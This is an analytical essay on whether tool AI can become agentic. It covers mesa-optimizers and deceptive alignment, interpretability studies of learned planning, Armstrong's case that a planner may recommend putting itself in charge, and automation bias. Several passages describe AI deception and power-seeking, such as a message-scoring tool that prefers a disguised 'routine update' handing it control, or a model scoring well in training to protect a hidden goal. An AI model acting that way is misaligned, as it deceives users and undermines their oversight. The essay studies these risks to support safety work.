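A program that simply predicts the camera signal needs bits to specify a universe and the camera's place and time in it. A program that contains a scheming civilisation also needs bits to specify a universe and a place from which to read the output, but the civilisation itself can choose to imitate a sequence that matters. If only one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, making this choice inside the program saves about 50 bits, which multiplies the program's weight by about a quadrillion. Even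 if there is only a 1% chance that the civilisation tries this, the saving shrinks by less than seven bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument: many programs contain agents with preferences, and those agents have both a motive to influence the predictions and the means to do so.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that a civilisation inside a simulated universe could not deliberately control the program's output, because nothing there reveals how the program turns events into output. The civilisation could not learn whether building a huge beacon would write a 1, write a 0 or do nothing. It would also have good reason not to change anything, because a wrong prediction would make the predictor discard its program.

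Christiano replied in the discussion that the civilisation could send its message in many ways at once, such as through extremely high-energy events and enormous structures. He thought a simple program would be more likely to read one of these than to read one ordinary camera. The dispute depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, so probably nobody can settle it.

No real computer can run every program for an unlimited time. A predictor that also penalised programs for running slowly would give much less weight to one that had to simulate the history of a universe. So Christiano's argument is not a forecast about actual products, but it is a reason to doubt that a system selected only for accuracy must be free of agents, since an agent can have its own reasons to be accurate for a while.

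### From subsystems to mesa-optimizers

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed a less exotic version of the problem in *Embedded Agency* (2018). Traditional theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is separate from the game and can consider every possibility in it. A real reasoner is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world, so it has to divide hard problems among subsystems, some of which may do searches of their own. If it searches for a subsystem that does well on a test, it may get one that optimizes for something merely correlated with doing well on the test. Demski and Garrabrant called the task of keeping the parts working toward the purpose of the whole "subsystem alignment".

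Garrabrant also co-wrote the later formal statement, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), with Evan Hubinger and others. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from that of the training procedure.

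Karnofsky's route planner is an optimizer by this definition because it searches for routes that score well, but it is not a mesa-optimizer, since programmers wrote the search and decided how to score routes. It shows that internal search is not necessarily dangerous. The risk depends on what the search is for, how broad it is, and what happens to its results.

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour an internal search when tasks are very varied, because one general method of planning may take up less of a network than separate responses to every situation. The case that worried them most, which they called deceptive alignment, requires much more than internal search. The mesa-optimizer must also have a long-term goal and represent the fact that it is being trained. It might then score well to keep the training procedure from changing its goal, and pursue that goal when training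 ends.

### Would accuracy or transparency be enough?

In the second of her 2014 guides to Bostrom's chapter, Grace questioned whether every powerful tool would be dangerous in the way he described. She imagined a tool that listens to a person's plan and describes its main consequences. It would count as an optimization process in a broad sense, because it would produce a very apt description out of an enormous number of possible ones. But it would select descriptions for their accuracy rather than their effects. It might not even search, since it could get from the plan to the description in one complicated calculation.

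A strong reply to the claim that powerful search amounts to having a goal is that a tool that prefers true descriptions has no reason to prefer a world in which people are easier to describe. This holds provided that its training checks each description against what happened in cases the tool could not influence. Otherwise, it could have the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts that Yudkowsky raised in 2012.

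Grace's distinction does less to answer the worry that planners could arise in training. It concerns what training rewards, and even if training rewards only accuracy, the network could contain a planner that is accurate because accuracy serves its other aims. It seems fair to expect fewer such aims from a network trained only to match fixed records than from one rewarded for influencing events.

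A member of the reading group suggested transparency as a safeguard and gave the example of a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of requirements. It might, for instance, produce a timetable with no clashes. Its user can pause it halfway and predict its next steps exactly, even without knowing what answer it will reach. The member was confident that no agent would emerge in such a program, and thought that only opaque searches, such as those involving neural networks, could produce one.

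That is probably right for solvers of this kind. But Bostrom's other problem remains, because a perfectly transparent solver can still return a timetable that meets every written requirement and is useless to the school. Programmers also have not found a transparent method that can write an essay or diagnose an unusual illness as well as a large neural network can. Combining the two approaches may not help much, since AlphaGo's tree search was easy to follow but relied on neural networks that were hard to interpret.

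### Gwern's second thoughts after GPT-3

In his essay, Gwern repeated Bostrom's warning that a tool could discover dangerous strategies while "planning how to plan". He later added that this had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be so good at imitating agents.

In a forum comment in late 2021, Gwern went further and compared agency to security flaws in software, which appear by default and are hard to keep out. On this view, people should not assume that a capable system lacks agency just because nobody tried to build it in.

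GPT-3 makes the worry more concrete, though it differs from the program Bostrom imagined, which plans in order to find an answer. GPT-3 produced plans because much of its training text was written by planners, and predicting what a planner will write often requires some grasp of the planner's goals. So a user could get goal-directed text from a system its developers had trained only for accuracy. But GPT-3 could imitate a scheming villain in one conversation and the detective in the next, which suggests that it did not have the goals of either. Its plans were also only text until a person or another program carried them out.

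### Looking for plans inside networks

Until recently, the case for internal planners was based on theory and analogy. A network can perform well by planning or by applying a huge number of learned rules of thumb, and its outputs often look the same either way. Researchers now try to tell which it is doing by examining its activations, the numbers inside the network. They can train a probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact from the activations, such as the move after next. They can also change the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes, since a network may contain information it never uses.

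Erik Jenner and colleagues used both methods in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. The program normally runs a tree search too, but they left that out, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They tested it on about 22,000 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not.

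For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, ran the network again, and copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the network had probably been using information stored at that square. The destination square of the player's *next* move, after the opponent's reply, often mattered a lot, even though the network only had to output the current move. A probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network favored a single line of play.

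This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but weaker evidence that it searches, because search involves comparing many lines of play rather than following one. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) later found signs that the same network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot with the position. The network had also learned from moves selected by a tree search, so it had the results of planning to imitate.

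Thomas Bush and colleagues found planning without such examples in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The network learned from 250 million steps of play, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules.

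Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs mapped what the network was going to do. The map developed as the network computed, with routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the network often followed it. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving.

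Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had studied a similar network, with 1.29 million parameters, in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024). They found that it sometimes walked in circles before attempting a hard level. Each move allowed another round of computation, so circling gave it time to work out a solution. The network had learned to act in ways that got it more computation, which resembles Bostrom's second point of failure on a very small scale, since the only resource it could gain was a few extra turns in a game.

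Language models provide evidence from systems that people use to answer questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable ideas, then traced how these patterns affect one another. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

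When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, inserting a word this way made the model end the line with it about 70% of the time. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

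Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this kind of evidence is still patchy. Other models seem to work differently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same poetry task to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, and found that it improvised. On programming problems, the model planned only some of the time, even within one answer.

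### From a plan to a goal

The experiments are strong evidence that a system can plan without anyone programming it to. They also suggest that planning develops in tools, as Bostrom and Gwern argued, since a chess network that recommends one move and a language model that completes a poem can leave every action to a person.

But none of these networks showed a goal about the world. The Sokoban network planned how to move boxes on a small grid. It had no information about the computer it ran on or the people who could turn it off, so it could not have planned to protect itself from them. Claude planned one line of a couplet, and choosing words to complete that line does not require a preference about what the reader does afterwards.

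To have a goal about the world, a network would have to represent things outside its immediate task, choose outputs at least partly for their effects on those things, and pursue roughly the same outcome in different situations. The last requirement matters because a model that adopts whatever aim its latest prompt describes has no goal of its own. Large language models already represent a great deal about the world, including facts about AI systems and how people train them. Evidence is missing for the other two requirements, which the experiments on chess, Sokoban and poetry did not test.

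Training affects how likely a system is to meet these requirements. A recommender like YouTube's benefits from influencing people, whether or not anyone calls it a tool, while a chemical classifier that learns from fixed labels does not. A language model that practises long tasks on live computer systems can learn that more access or processing time helps it to finish, much as the Sokoban network learned to pace. Its owner can test for this by offering the model more computing power than the task needs, and can limit the damage with a spending cap that the model cannot change.

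## Would a planning tool recommend turning itself into an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (July 2014) that a plan that puts the tool in charge may be the best answer to the user's question. A tool doesn't need a hidden planner or a goal of its own to produce such a plan.

1. A user asks the tool for the best plan for achieving some goal.
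2. The plan has to be realistic and stay within the user's resources, such as energy, money and influence.
3. The best plan makes the most effective use of those resources.
4. The tool is one of them, and may be more capable than anything else the user has.
5. So for many goals, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

"Want" in the title means only that the plan to turn the tool into an agent ranks highest. This effect need not be obvious from the plan, since a complicated plan could convert the tool as a side effect or copy its software into a program that acts. Armstrong added that consulting the tool frequently could indirectly lead to the same result.

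The argument assumes that the tool can add something after it has produced the plan. Suppose $a$ is an action, $u$ is the score, and $s$ is information that arrives only later, such as the day's traffic. Someone who can wait for $s$ before choosing does at least as well on average as someone who has to commit beforehand:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a u(a,s)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\left[u(a,s)\right]$$

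The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever happens. A tool that has found a mathematical proof, for example, has nothing left to control. Putting the tool in charge helps when conditions change faster than a person can consult it again, or when the plan is too intricate for people to follow. Many goals involve such conditions, but Armstrong's claim that the conversion plan is best for "almost any goal" seems too strong.

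### A delivery firm's three plans

Suppose a delivery firm asks a tool how to cut next year's fuel bill, and the tool scores each plan by the expected saving in millions of dollars. (The figures are invented, and the side effects are in the same units as the savings.)

| Plan | Saving | Side effects | Saving minus side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers to use less fuel | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
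| Have staff follow a better weekly schedule | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Let the tool control dispatch and reroute every van | 9 | 5 | 4 |

If the tool ranks plans only by savings, it recommends putting itself in charge of dispatch. If it may not count itself as a resource, it recommends the weekly schedule. But the rule has to exclude more than this copy of the program. If the firm could pay a contractor $1 million to build a similar controller, that plan would still save $8 million, more than the schedule would.

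Another remedy is to penalise side effects. Armstrong, in *AI safety*, a set of slides, writes the penalised score as

$$U = u - R$$

where $R$ measures how different the world would be with the AI from how it would be without it. In the table, the penalty moves the schedule to the top. The result depends on how heavily the penalty counts, though. If the firm multiplies $R$ by a weight $w$, the controller wins when $w$ is below 0.75, the schedule when it is between 0.75 and 4, and driver training when it is between 4 and 8. Above 8, every plan scores worse than doing nothing.

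Measuring $R$ is harder than choosing $w$. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a general definition of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such work, still listed this definition as an unsolved problem. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure probably has to depend on what people value. At the delivery firm, somebody would have to decide that drivers' missed meal breaks matter and that a different order of deliveries does not. Armstrong also argued, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), that an agent can undermine some penalties by building another agent, which is much the same loophole as the contractor's controller.

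The firm could instead ask for any plan that meets a savings target. With a target of 5, the schedule and the controller both qualify, so the tool could recommend either. With a target of 8, only the controller qualifies.

Armstrong had attacked this remedy in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), and he called the argument about tools a somewhat weaker version of the argument in that paper. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option expected to reach a set level, while a maximiser always takes the best. Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily reach its level by becoming a maximiser. One commenter gave an admittedly contrived example in which a satisficer on a game show has a target of nine paperclips on average. A coin toss decides whether it gets eight paperclips or goes on to a round where it can take nine or hold out for ten. A satisficer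 would take the nine, so its average is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and average exactly nine, so the satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself before the toss.

Other commenters answered that a satisficer already on course to meet its target has no reason to change. That seems right, and it makes a modest target a partial safeguard. The version of the argument about tools has a further weakness, because a tool, unlike a satisficer, cannot rewrite itself and needs someone to carry out its plan.

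### Is it already an agent, and can it be told to stop?

One commenter under the 2014 post objected that a system able to plan its own conversion is already an agent by definition. Armstrong replied that it could just be ranking plans by quality, and the top plan could be to use this piece of software as an agent. His reply holds in the delivery firm example. The tool evaluates how each plan would affect the fuel bill, but it runs only when someone asks and changes nothing until someone agrees. It doesn't need much self-awareness either, since an inventory of the firm's assets that includes "planning software" would be enough. If the commenter calls this an agent, then Karnofsky's tool was an agent from the start, and the label doesn't change which plan ranks first.

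Another commenter thought an AI would rather create more tools than create agents, because agents are harder to predict. This is reasonable, since unpredictability can lower an agent's score. If the controller had a 40% chance of failing and saving nothing, its expected saving would be 5.4, less than the schedule's. But this penalty shrinks as the tool gets better at forecasting what the controller would do.

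The longest dispute was about bounded tasks. A critic argued that a tool does nothing by default, so one told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created agents that carried on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the calculation but does not limit what the plan does. The critic clarified that the human's task was itself finite, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not become an agent that makes paperclips forever. Armstrong replied that anyone who could write a goal bounded in this sense would have solved the problem of reduced impact and most of the problem of making AI friendly.

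The critic said he did this whenever he used Google Maps, which doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Someone else pointed out that Google's programmers had already limited the search to driving routes to the destination. The critic thought that a machine with human-level language would narrow the search itself, since understanding a sentence means ruling out what the speaker didn't mean.

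This last point has held up well, because language models are now good at working out what a request leaves unsaid. But a tool can infer a limit and still produce a plan that breaks it. If it ranks plans only by fuel saved, it may correctly infer that the drivers want their meal breaks and still give the breaks no weight. A finite task can also have lasting effects. One commenter imagined a machine with two modules for two kinds of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of one kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the other module on eBay, even though the owner may need it tomorrow. A commenter on the 2011 post had warned that a satisficer might build a "minion" to gather resources, and that the minion could keep going after its maker was satisfied.

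Armstrong's critic is therefore right about route planners, which can only answer with routes. The argument applies to planners that can consider almost any action, and Armstrong did not show how common those would be. When another commenter complained about vague hypotheticals, Armstrong replied that he could easily construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent. He said the real question was how far the toy case generalised, and that answering it would be a much longer project. His slides list turning into a maximiser as a flaw of both satisficers and tools, but with a question mark only for tools.

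### Would the tool say so openly?

If a tool openly recommends putting itself in charge, the user can refuse. One commenter thought that a tool asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer might well recommend that people remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer. But the commenter argued that it would have no reason to disguise a scheme for gaining power as a genetic treatment, because the disguise would do nothing to cure cancer.

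Whether that is true depends on whether the tool scores plans or messages, a distinction Grace drew in her second guide to Bostrom's chapter. The difference might look like this for the delivery firm.

| What the tool displays | Saving if the user follows it | Chance that the user follows it | Expected saving from displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow this weekly schedule" | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
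| "Give this program control of dispatch" | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| "Install this routine update", which gives the program control of dispatch | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |

A tool that scores plans counts only the savings, so the honest and disguised versions of the controller plan tie at 9. A tool that scores messages multiplies the savings by the chance that the user goes along with the plan, so the disguised version scores highest by a wide margin and the honest one scores lowest. Grace accepted that even when a tool scores plans, the user might not notice a perverse way a plan would work out, but nothing would have designed the plan to hide it.

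Armstrong's reply to the commenter describes a harder case, a tool that looks for the plan most likely to succeed *if people carry it out*. The tool compares two versions of a plan to make it an agent and give it resources. One version has an accurate description, while the other is titled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". If people start to carry out the accurate version, somebody will notice what is happening and stop it, so the misleading version scores higher. In the delivery example, if drivers who read the accurate description would block the change half the time, that version's score falls from 9 to 4.5.

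So scoring plans stops rewarding the tool for persuading the user to begin, but still rewards it for misleading anyone who could interfere later. The remedy would be for the tool to choose the plan first and then write a description that is judged separately for accuracy. A plan that relied on fooling the drivers would then have to include "tell the drivers this is a routine update" as a step, which the user could read and reject.

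A member of Grace's reading group suggested something similar. The user would ask what some person or group could do to achieve a goal, and the tool would reason as if it could decide what they did, without having to persuade them. He added that the user should never choose a tool AI as that person or group.

A broad enough search can turn up a misleading plan even if it doesn't favor such plans. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Armstrong imagined an AI that designs future worlds to look wonderful to human inspectors while concealing something terrible. He used the AI only to show that such worlds are possible. If they are, he argued, people who search through possible futures without constraints might find one and choose it, whatever criterion they use. This doesn't undo Grace's distinction, because finding a misleading plan by chance should be much rarer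 than finding one with a search that favors plans that mislead people. But the user's approval does become less reliable as the number of options grows.

Showing people a tool's ranked plans still helps when the ranking criterion is wrong. In his 2012 post, Armstrong imagined a list on which plan after plan kills or lobotomises everyone. The list might include no good plans, but programmers could learn from it that the criterion didn't match what they meant, and correct the machine. This works only if people understand the plans and can read them safely.

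A user may also accept an honest recommendation. If Google's cooling system had proposed the move to direct control, the proposal would have been ordinary business advice. A user who knowingly agrees can at least set limits before handing over control, as Google did.

### Armstrong's conditions of 2015

Armstrong returned to the subject in *AI: requirements for pernicious policies* (July 2015). The researcher Eric Drexler had recently divided AI systems into problem solvers such as calculators, advisers such as route planners, and actors. Armstrong thought this was the wrong division for judging safety. He asked instead how likely a system was to carry out a "pernicious policy", meaning one that scores high on the system's objective but is not at all what anyone intended. That depends on four questions:

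- Do such policies exist, and are there many?
- Can the AI find them?
- Can it test them, in the sense of establishing that they score high?
- Would it choose to carry them out?

Nearly any system could lead to disaster through some series of outputs. Even a calculator could in theory display messages that manipulated its readers into one. But a system that controls a nuclear arsenal has many more ways to cause a disaster than one that only gives advice, which generally has to work through people. Owners can reduce the number further by restricting what a system may output. Armstrong suggests in his slides an oracle that only picks from a numbered list, for example of stocks, in cases where people can later check the answer. If the delivery firm wrote the list of plans itself and left out the controller, the tool could not recommend it.

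Whether an AI can find a pernicious policy depends on how powerful and unrestricted its search is, regardless of what the AI does with the answer. A calculator, for example, can't find one because its program is too simple.

Armstrong was most interested in testing. A system with a detailed model of the world can test a policy in that model, even if it "cares" only about the model. He thought objectives that detailed were unlikely, but a system with a simple objective could instead learn from repeated contact with people. A translation program rewarded for accuracy might find that manipulating the people who give the rewards works better than translating well. Resetting the program periodically and using more objective rewards would make this less likely. Developers can also do the testing unknowingly by trying many designs and keeping the ones whose results they like.

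The last question is how the AI chooses a policy. A maximiser carries out whatever scores highest, so its designers have to make sure that pernicious policies score low. A satisficer might not choose a pernicious policy even when one exists. A tool only displays the policy it chooses, so a user also has to agree to it.

A calculator is safe because of a combination of features. Armstrong argued that a more powerful system can't be shown to be safe just by saying that it's only a solver or that its objective is simple. He also warned against confusing "not certainly safe" with "likely to be dangerous". The 2014 argument supports the first claim much better than the second.

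Today's language models meet some of these conditions. They can consider almost any kind of plan, and their training data describes AI agents, so they can suggest using one without a long search. It is less certain that they can test such a plan, because predicting how a controller would affect a particular firm is much harder than describing the controller.

Language models' advice does lean toward AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared on 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often AI should appear on such lists, so the researchers also asked for salary estimates, which they could compare with official records. Replacing a job's title with that of a closely matched AI job raised the models' estimates by about 10%, while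 the actual difference in pay was under 3%. This is decent evidence that models overrate AI, but the cause could be enthusiasm in the text they learned from. A closer test of Armstrong's argument would be to have a model plan for a user who could put that model in charge, then check whether it recommended doing so more often than the likely results justified.

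## Does using a tool over and over make it an agent?

A tool that only answers questions can end up running a business if somebody repeatedly asks it what to do next and follows its answers. A baker could use a language model this way, for example.

1. She describes the situation, including today's stock and yesterday's sales.
2. She asks which action would do most for her profits.
3. She carries out the answer, for example by baking 20 fewer loaves.
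4. She adds the result to her description.
5. The next morning she asks again.

The model only answers questions, but together with the baker and her notes it forms a system that pursues a goal, adjusts to what happens and carries on after a bad day. That is most of what people expect of an agent. Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 used the same loop, with software in place of the baker.

### What the loop adds and what it leaves out

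Let $f$ be the tool, $G$ the goal stated in the question, and $h_t$ the record so far. Each answer $a_t$ and its result $o_t$ become part of the next input:

$$a_t = f(h_t, G), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

A tool that keeps nothing between questions can still be part of a loop that runs for years. The tool never changes, but a record kept outside it supplies memory, the results supply feedback, and repeated use supplies persistence.

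Using a tool in a loop doesn't make it aim for good results in later rounds. Its answers take later rounds into account only as far as the question does. Suppose that a discount would bring the baker $120 of profit today but only $60 tomorrow, because customers would stock up, while her usual prices would bring $100 each day. If she asks how to earn the most today, the answer is to offer the discount. If she asks how to earn the most over both days, the answer is to keep her usual prices, which would bring $200 instead of $180.

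Even when the question covers a whole year, nothing in the tool's design favours advice that would encourage further use, make tomorrow's question easier or make the baker dependent on it. That would change if a developer trained the tool on results across many rounds, for example by rewarding advice after which customers used the tool again. A very long-range question could also have some of the same effect, because the best plan for the year might include keeping the tool in use, as with Armstrong's planner that recommends itself.

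### When a program carries out the answers

The baker could have software send the questions, order the flour and set the prices. The combined system would then act without approval and choose its actions for their effects, even though the tool itself hadn't changed. Whether a program counts as a tool or an agent therefore depends on what it is connected to. People began running language models in loops like this in 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3, and the practice is common in 2026.

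When a program repeatedly queries a tool and acts on its answers, a developer can learn less by testing the tool on separate questions, because each answer changes the situation behind the next question. For example, slightly optimistic sales forecasts could lead a store to overstock and then discount its goods, and the next forecasts would be based on the discounted sales.

In some ways, though, this is the easiest version to control. The goal is written in the wrapper, where the owner can read and change it. The owner can also limit spending, cap the number of rounds or stop the program. These safeguards work only if the owner controls the wrapper and the loop has no way to alter it.

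### When a person approves without checking

A person can stay in the loop while contributing almost nothing to the decisions. Sotala described how a contained AI could end up effectively in control because the people who should verify its advice lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to do so. He drew on Friedman and Kahn's (1992) discussion of APACHE, a program that advises doctors. They argued that as the medical profession came to trust APACHE, doctors might follow its recommendations automatically and find them harder and harder to challenge, until the program in effect determined clinical decisions.

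Hospitals used a computer system called APACHE to judge when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings warned that overworked staff might still come to treat its advice as the default because it had so often been accurate, and that they could tell themselves the computer had made the decision to end life support. Cummings gave no evidence that hospitals had used APACHE this way.

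People may defer to an AI out of fear of blame as well as trust. In the 2018 summary, Sotala imagined an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. Suppose that overruling good advice would hurt a manager ten times as much as following bad advice, because others would share the blame for following it. The manager should then overrule the AI only when more than 91% sure that it is wrong. If the two mistakes would harm the company equally, the company would want the manager to overrule the AI whenever the manager is more than 50% sure.

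Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Cummings reports a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 subjects followed wrong automated instructions that they could have checked against other evidence.

In a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

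| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so someone who copied them all would have scored 70%. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would score about 62%, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. Even when the suggestion was right, readers gave a different rating about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply copying. But only the very experienced readers would have scored higher than someone who did, by about one percentage point.

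The product was fictitious, and a real one that failed on 30% of cases might not stay in use for long. It is unclear whether this makes the results too pessimistic, because people might check a more reliable product even less. The table also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. In another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy below what they achieved without AI, while correct advice helped a lot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which summarises that study, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for the tool proposal, because people would most want a very capable tool for questions they could not answer themselves.

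In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that, in everyday use, people accepted 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes some of this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% alone can't show how common that is, because most requests probably deserved approval. An employer could find out by occasionally inserting a request that staff should refuse. Anthropic instead let Claude Code work without asking each time by default on most plans, and said that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested.

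Weak checking matters more in a loop, because errors have more chances to get through. Suppose that one answer in 100 is harmful, that errors are independent, and that the loop runs for 200 rounds. The chance that at least one harmful action goes ahead is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - 0.01\,(1-c)\bigr)^{200}$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful answers that the reviewer catches. With no reviewer, the chance is 87%. A reviewer who catches 90% reduces it to 18%, but one who catches 20%, roughly the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists got past a wrong suggestion, reduces it only to 80%.

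Requiring people to justify their decisions can reduce over-reliance on a computer's advice. Cummings describes a flight simulator experiment in which subjects who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of this kind and performed better overall. This works only if "the computer recommended it" does not count as a justification. Sotala, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, points out that officials often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and that following an AI would protect them even better. Adding reviewers may not help, because people tend to feel less responsible when they share a task. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either, since they can increase trust in wrong answers.

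People also need time to check a computer's decisions. Cummings gives the example of the Patriot missile system in Iraq, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision and used confusing displays that were often wrong. Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three pilots.

When people approve a tool's output without checking it, the tool becomes an agent in the sense that its output takes effect without anyone really agreeing to it. The tool does not gain a new goal, and people can start checking again, though they may have lost the ability. Gwern compares this to drivers losing skill by following GPS directions.

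### When a whole population follows the advice

Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps, his example of a tool, had no single parameter it was trying to maximise. Gwern argued in a footnote to his essay that it does maximise use of the service and advertising revenue. Drivers follow its routes, their phones report the resulting traffic, and Google is "doubtless" always testing different versions on its users to see which increases use. Gwern concluded that Google Maps had evolved into a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function, whatever its designers had intended.

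Part of the question is what happens when many people follow the same kind of advice. Gwern's example is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from HEGL at Heidelberg University, works through the standard case, in which 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same end.

They can go through town A or town B. On the road from the start to A, the journey takes $T/100$ minutes, where $T$ is the number of drivers on that road, and the wide road from A to the end always takes 45. On the other route the order is reversed, with 45 minutes to B and then $T/100$ to the end. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs

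$$\frac{2000}{100} + 45 = 65 \text{ minutes}$$

Now the government opens a road between A and B that takes practically no time. The first driver to go from the start to A, across to B and on to the end needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 on a wide one, so the shortcut is always the fastest choice for each driver. When everyone takes it, the journey takes

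$$\frac{4000}{100} + 0 + \frac{4000}{100} = 80 \text{ minutes}$$

Nobody can do better by going back, because the old route would now take 85. Together, the drivers lose 1,000 hours on every trip.

A route planner that honestly gives each driver the fastest route will produce this result. It could do better by sending only some of them over the shortcut. (The rest split evenly between the old routes.)

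| Drivers sent over the shortcut | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 2,000 | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |

Average travel time is lowest when the planner sends 500 drivers over the shortcut. But then it has to give the other 3,500 a route that is 22.5 minutes slower, and choose each recommendation for its effect on traffic as a whole. Correcting the harm done by a simple tool in this way would make it more like an agent. This seems a better argument for Gwern's view than the paradox itself, which involves no goal beyond getting each driver home quickly. However, a city could instead charge for the shortcut or close it, without changing the planner. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway.

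The paradox doesn't require software either. Drivers who learned by trial and error would end up in the same jam, though a route planner probably causes the jam sooner and leaves fewer drivers on the old roads. Gwern says people regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles. He gives no measurements, so this is better evidence that people are annoyed than that the apps cause harm.

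Gwern's other point, about testing versions on users, comes closer to showing a goal. Suppose that one version of an app shows slightly optimistic arrival times and gets 1% more use. If the company always keeps the version that people use more, the app's estimates will drift toward optimism without anyone intending it. Unlike the baker's loop, this process favors versions for their effect on whether people come back.

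Gwern inferred what Google tests from how such companies usually work. Google's staff presumably also decide what to measure and what to launch, so one could just as well call the company the agent and the app its tool. Karnofsky's description still fits the search for a single route, and Gwern's fits the process that shapes the app over years. To judge how dangerous that process is, someone would have to check what the chosen measure rewards besides good directions.

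### Approval-directed agents

Christiano offered a constructive reply in 2014. His essay, which appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, accepts that people want systems that act without asking, but denies that such systems must pursue goals. A human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. At each step Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If $R(a)$ is that rating, $U$ is a score for outcomes and $s$ is the situation, the two designs are

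$$\text{approval-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid s] \qquad \text{goal-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]$$

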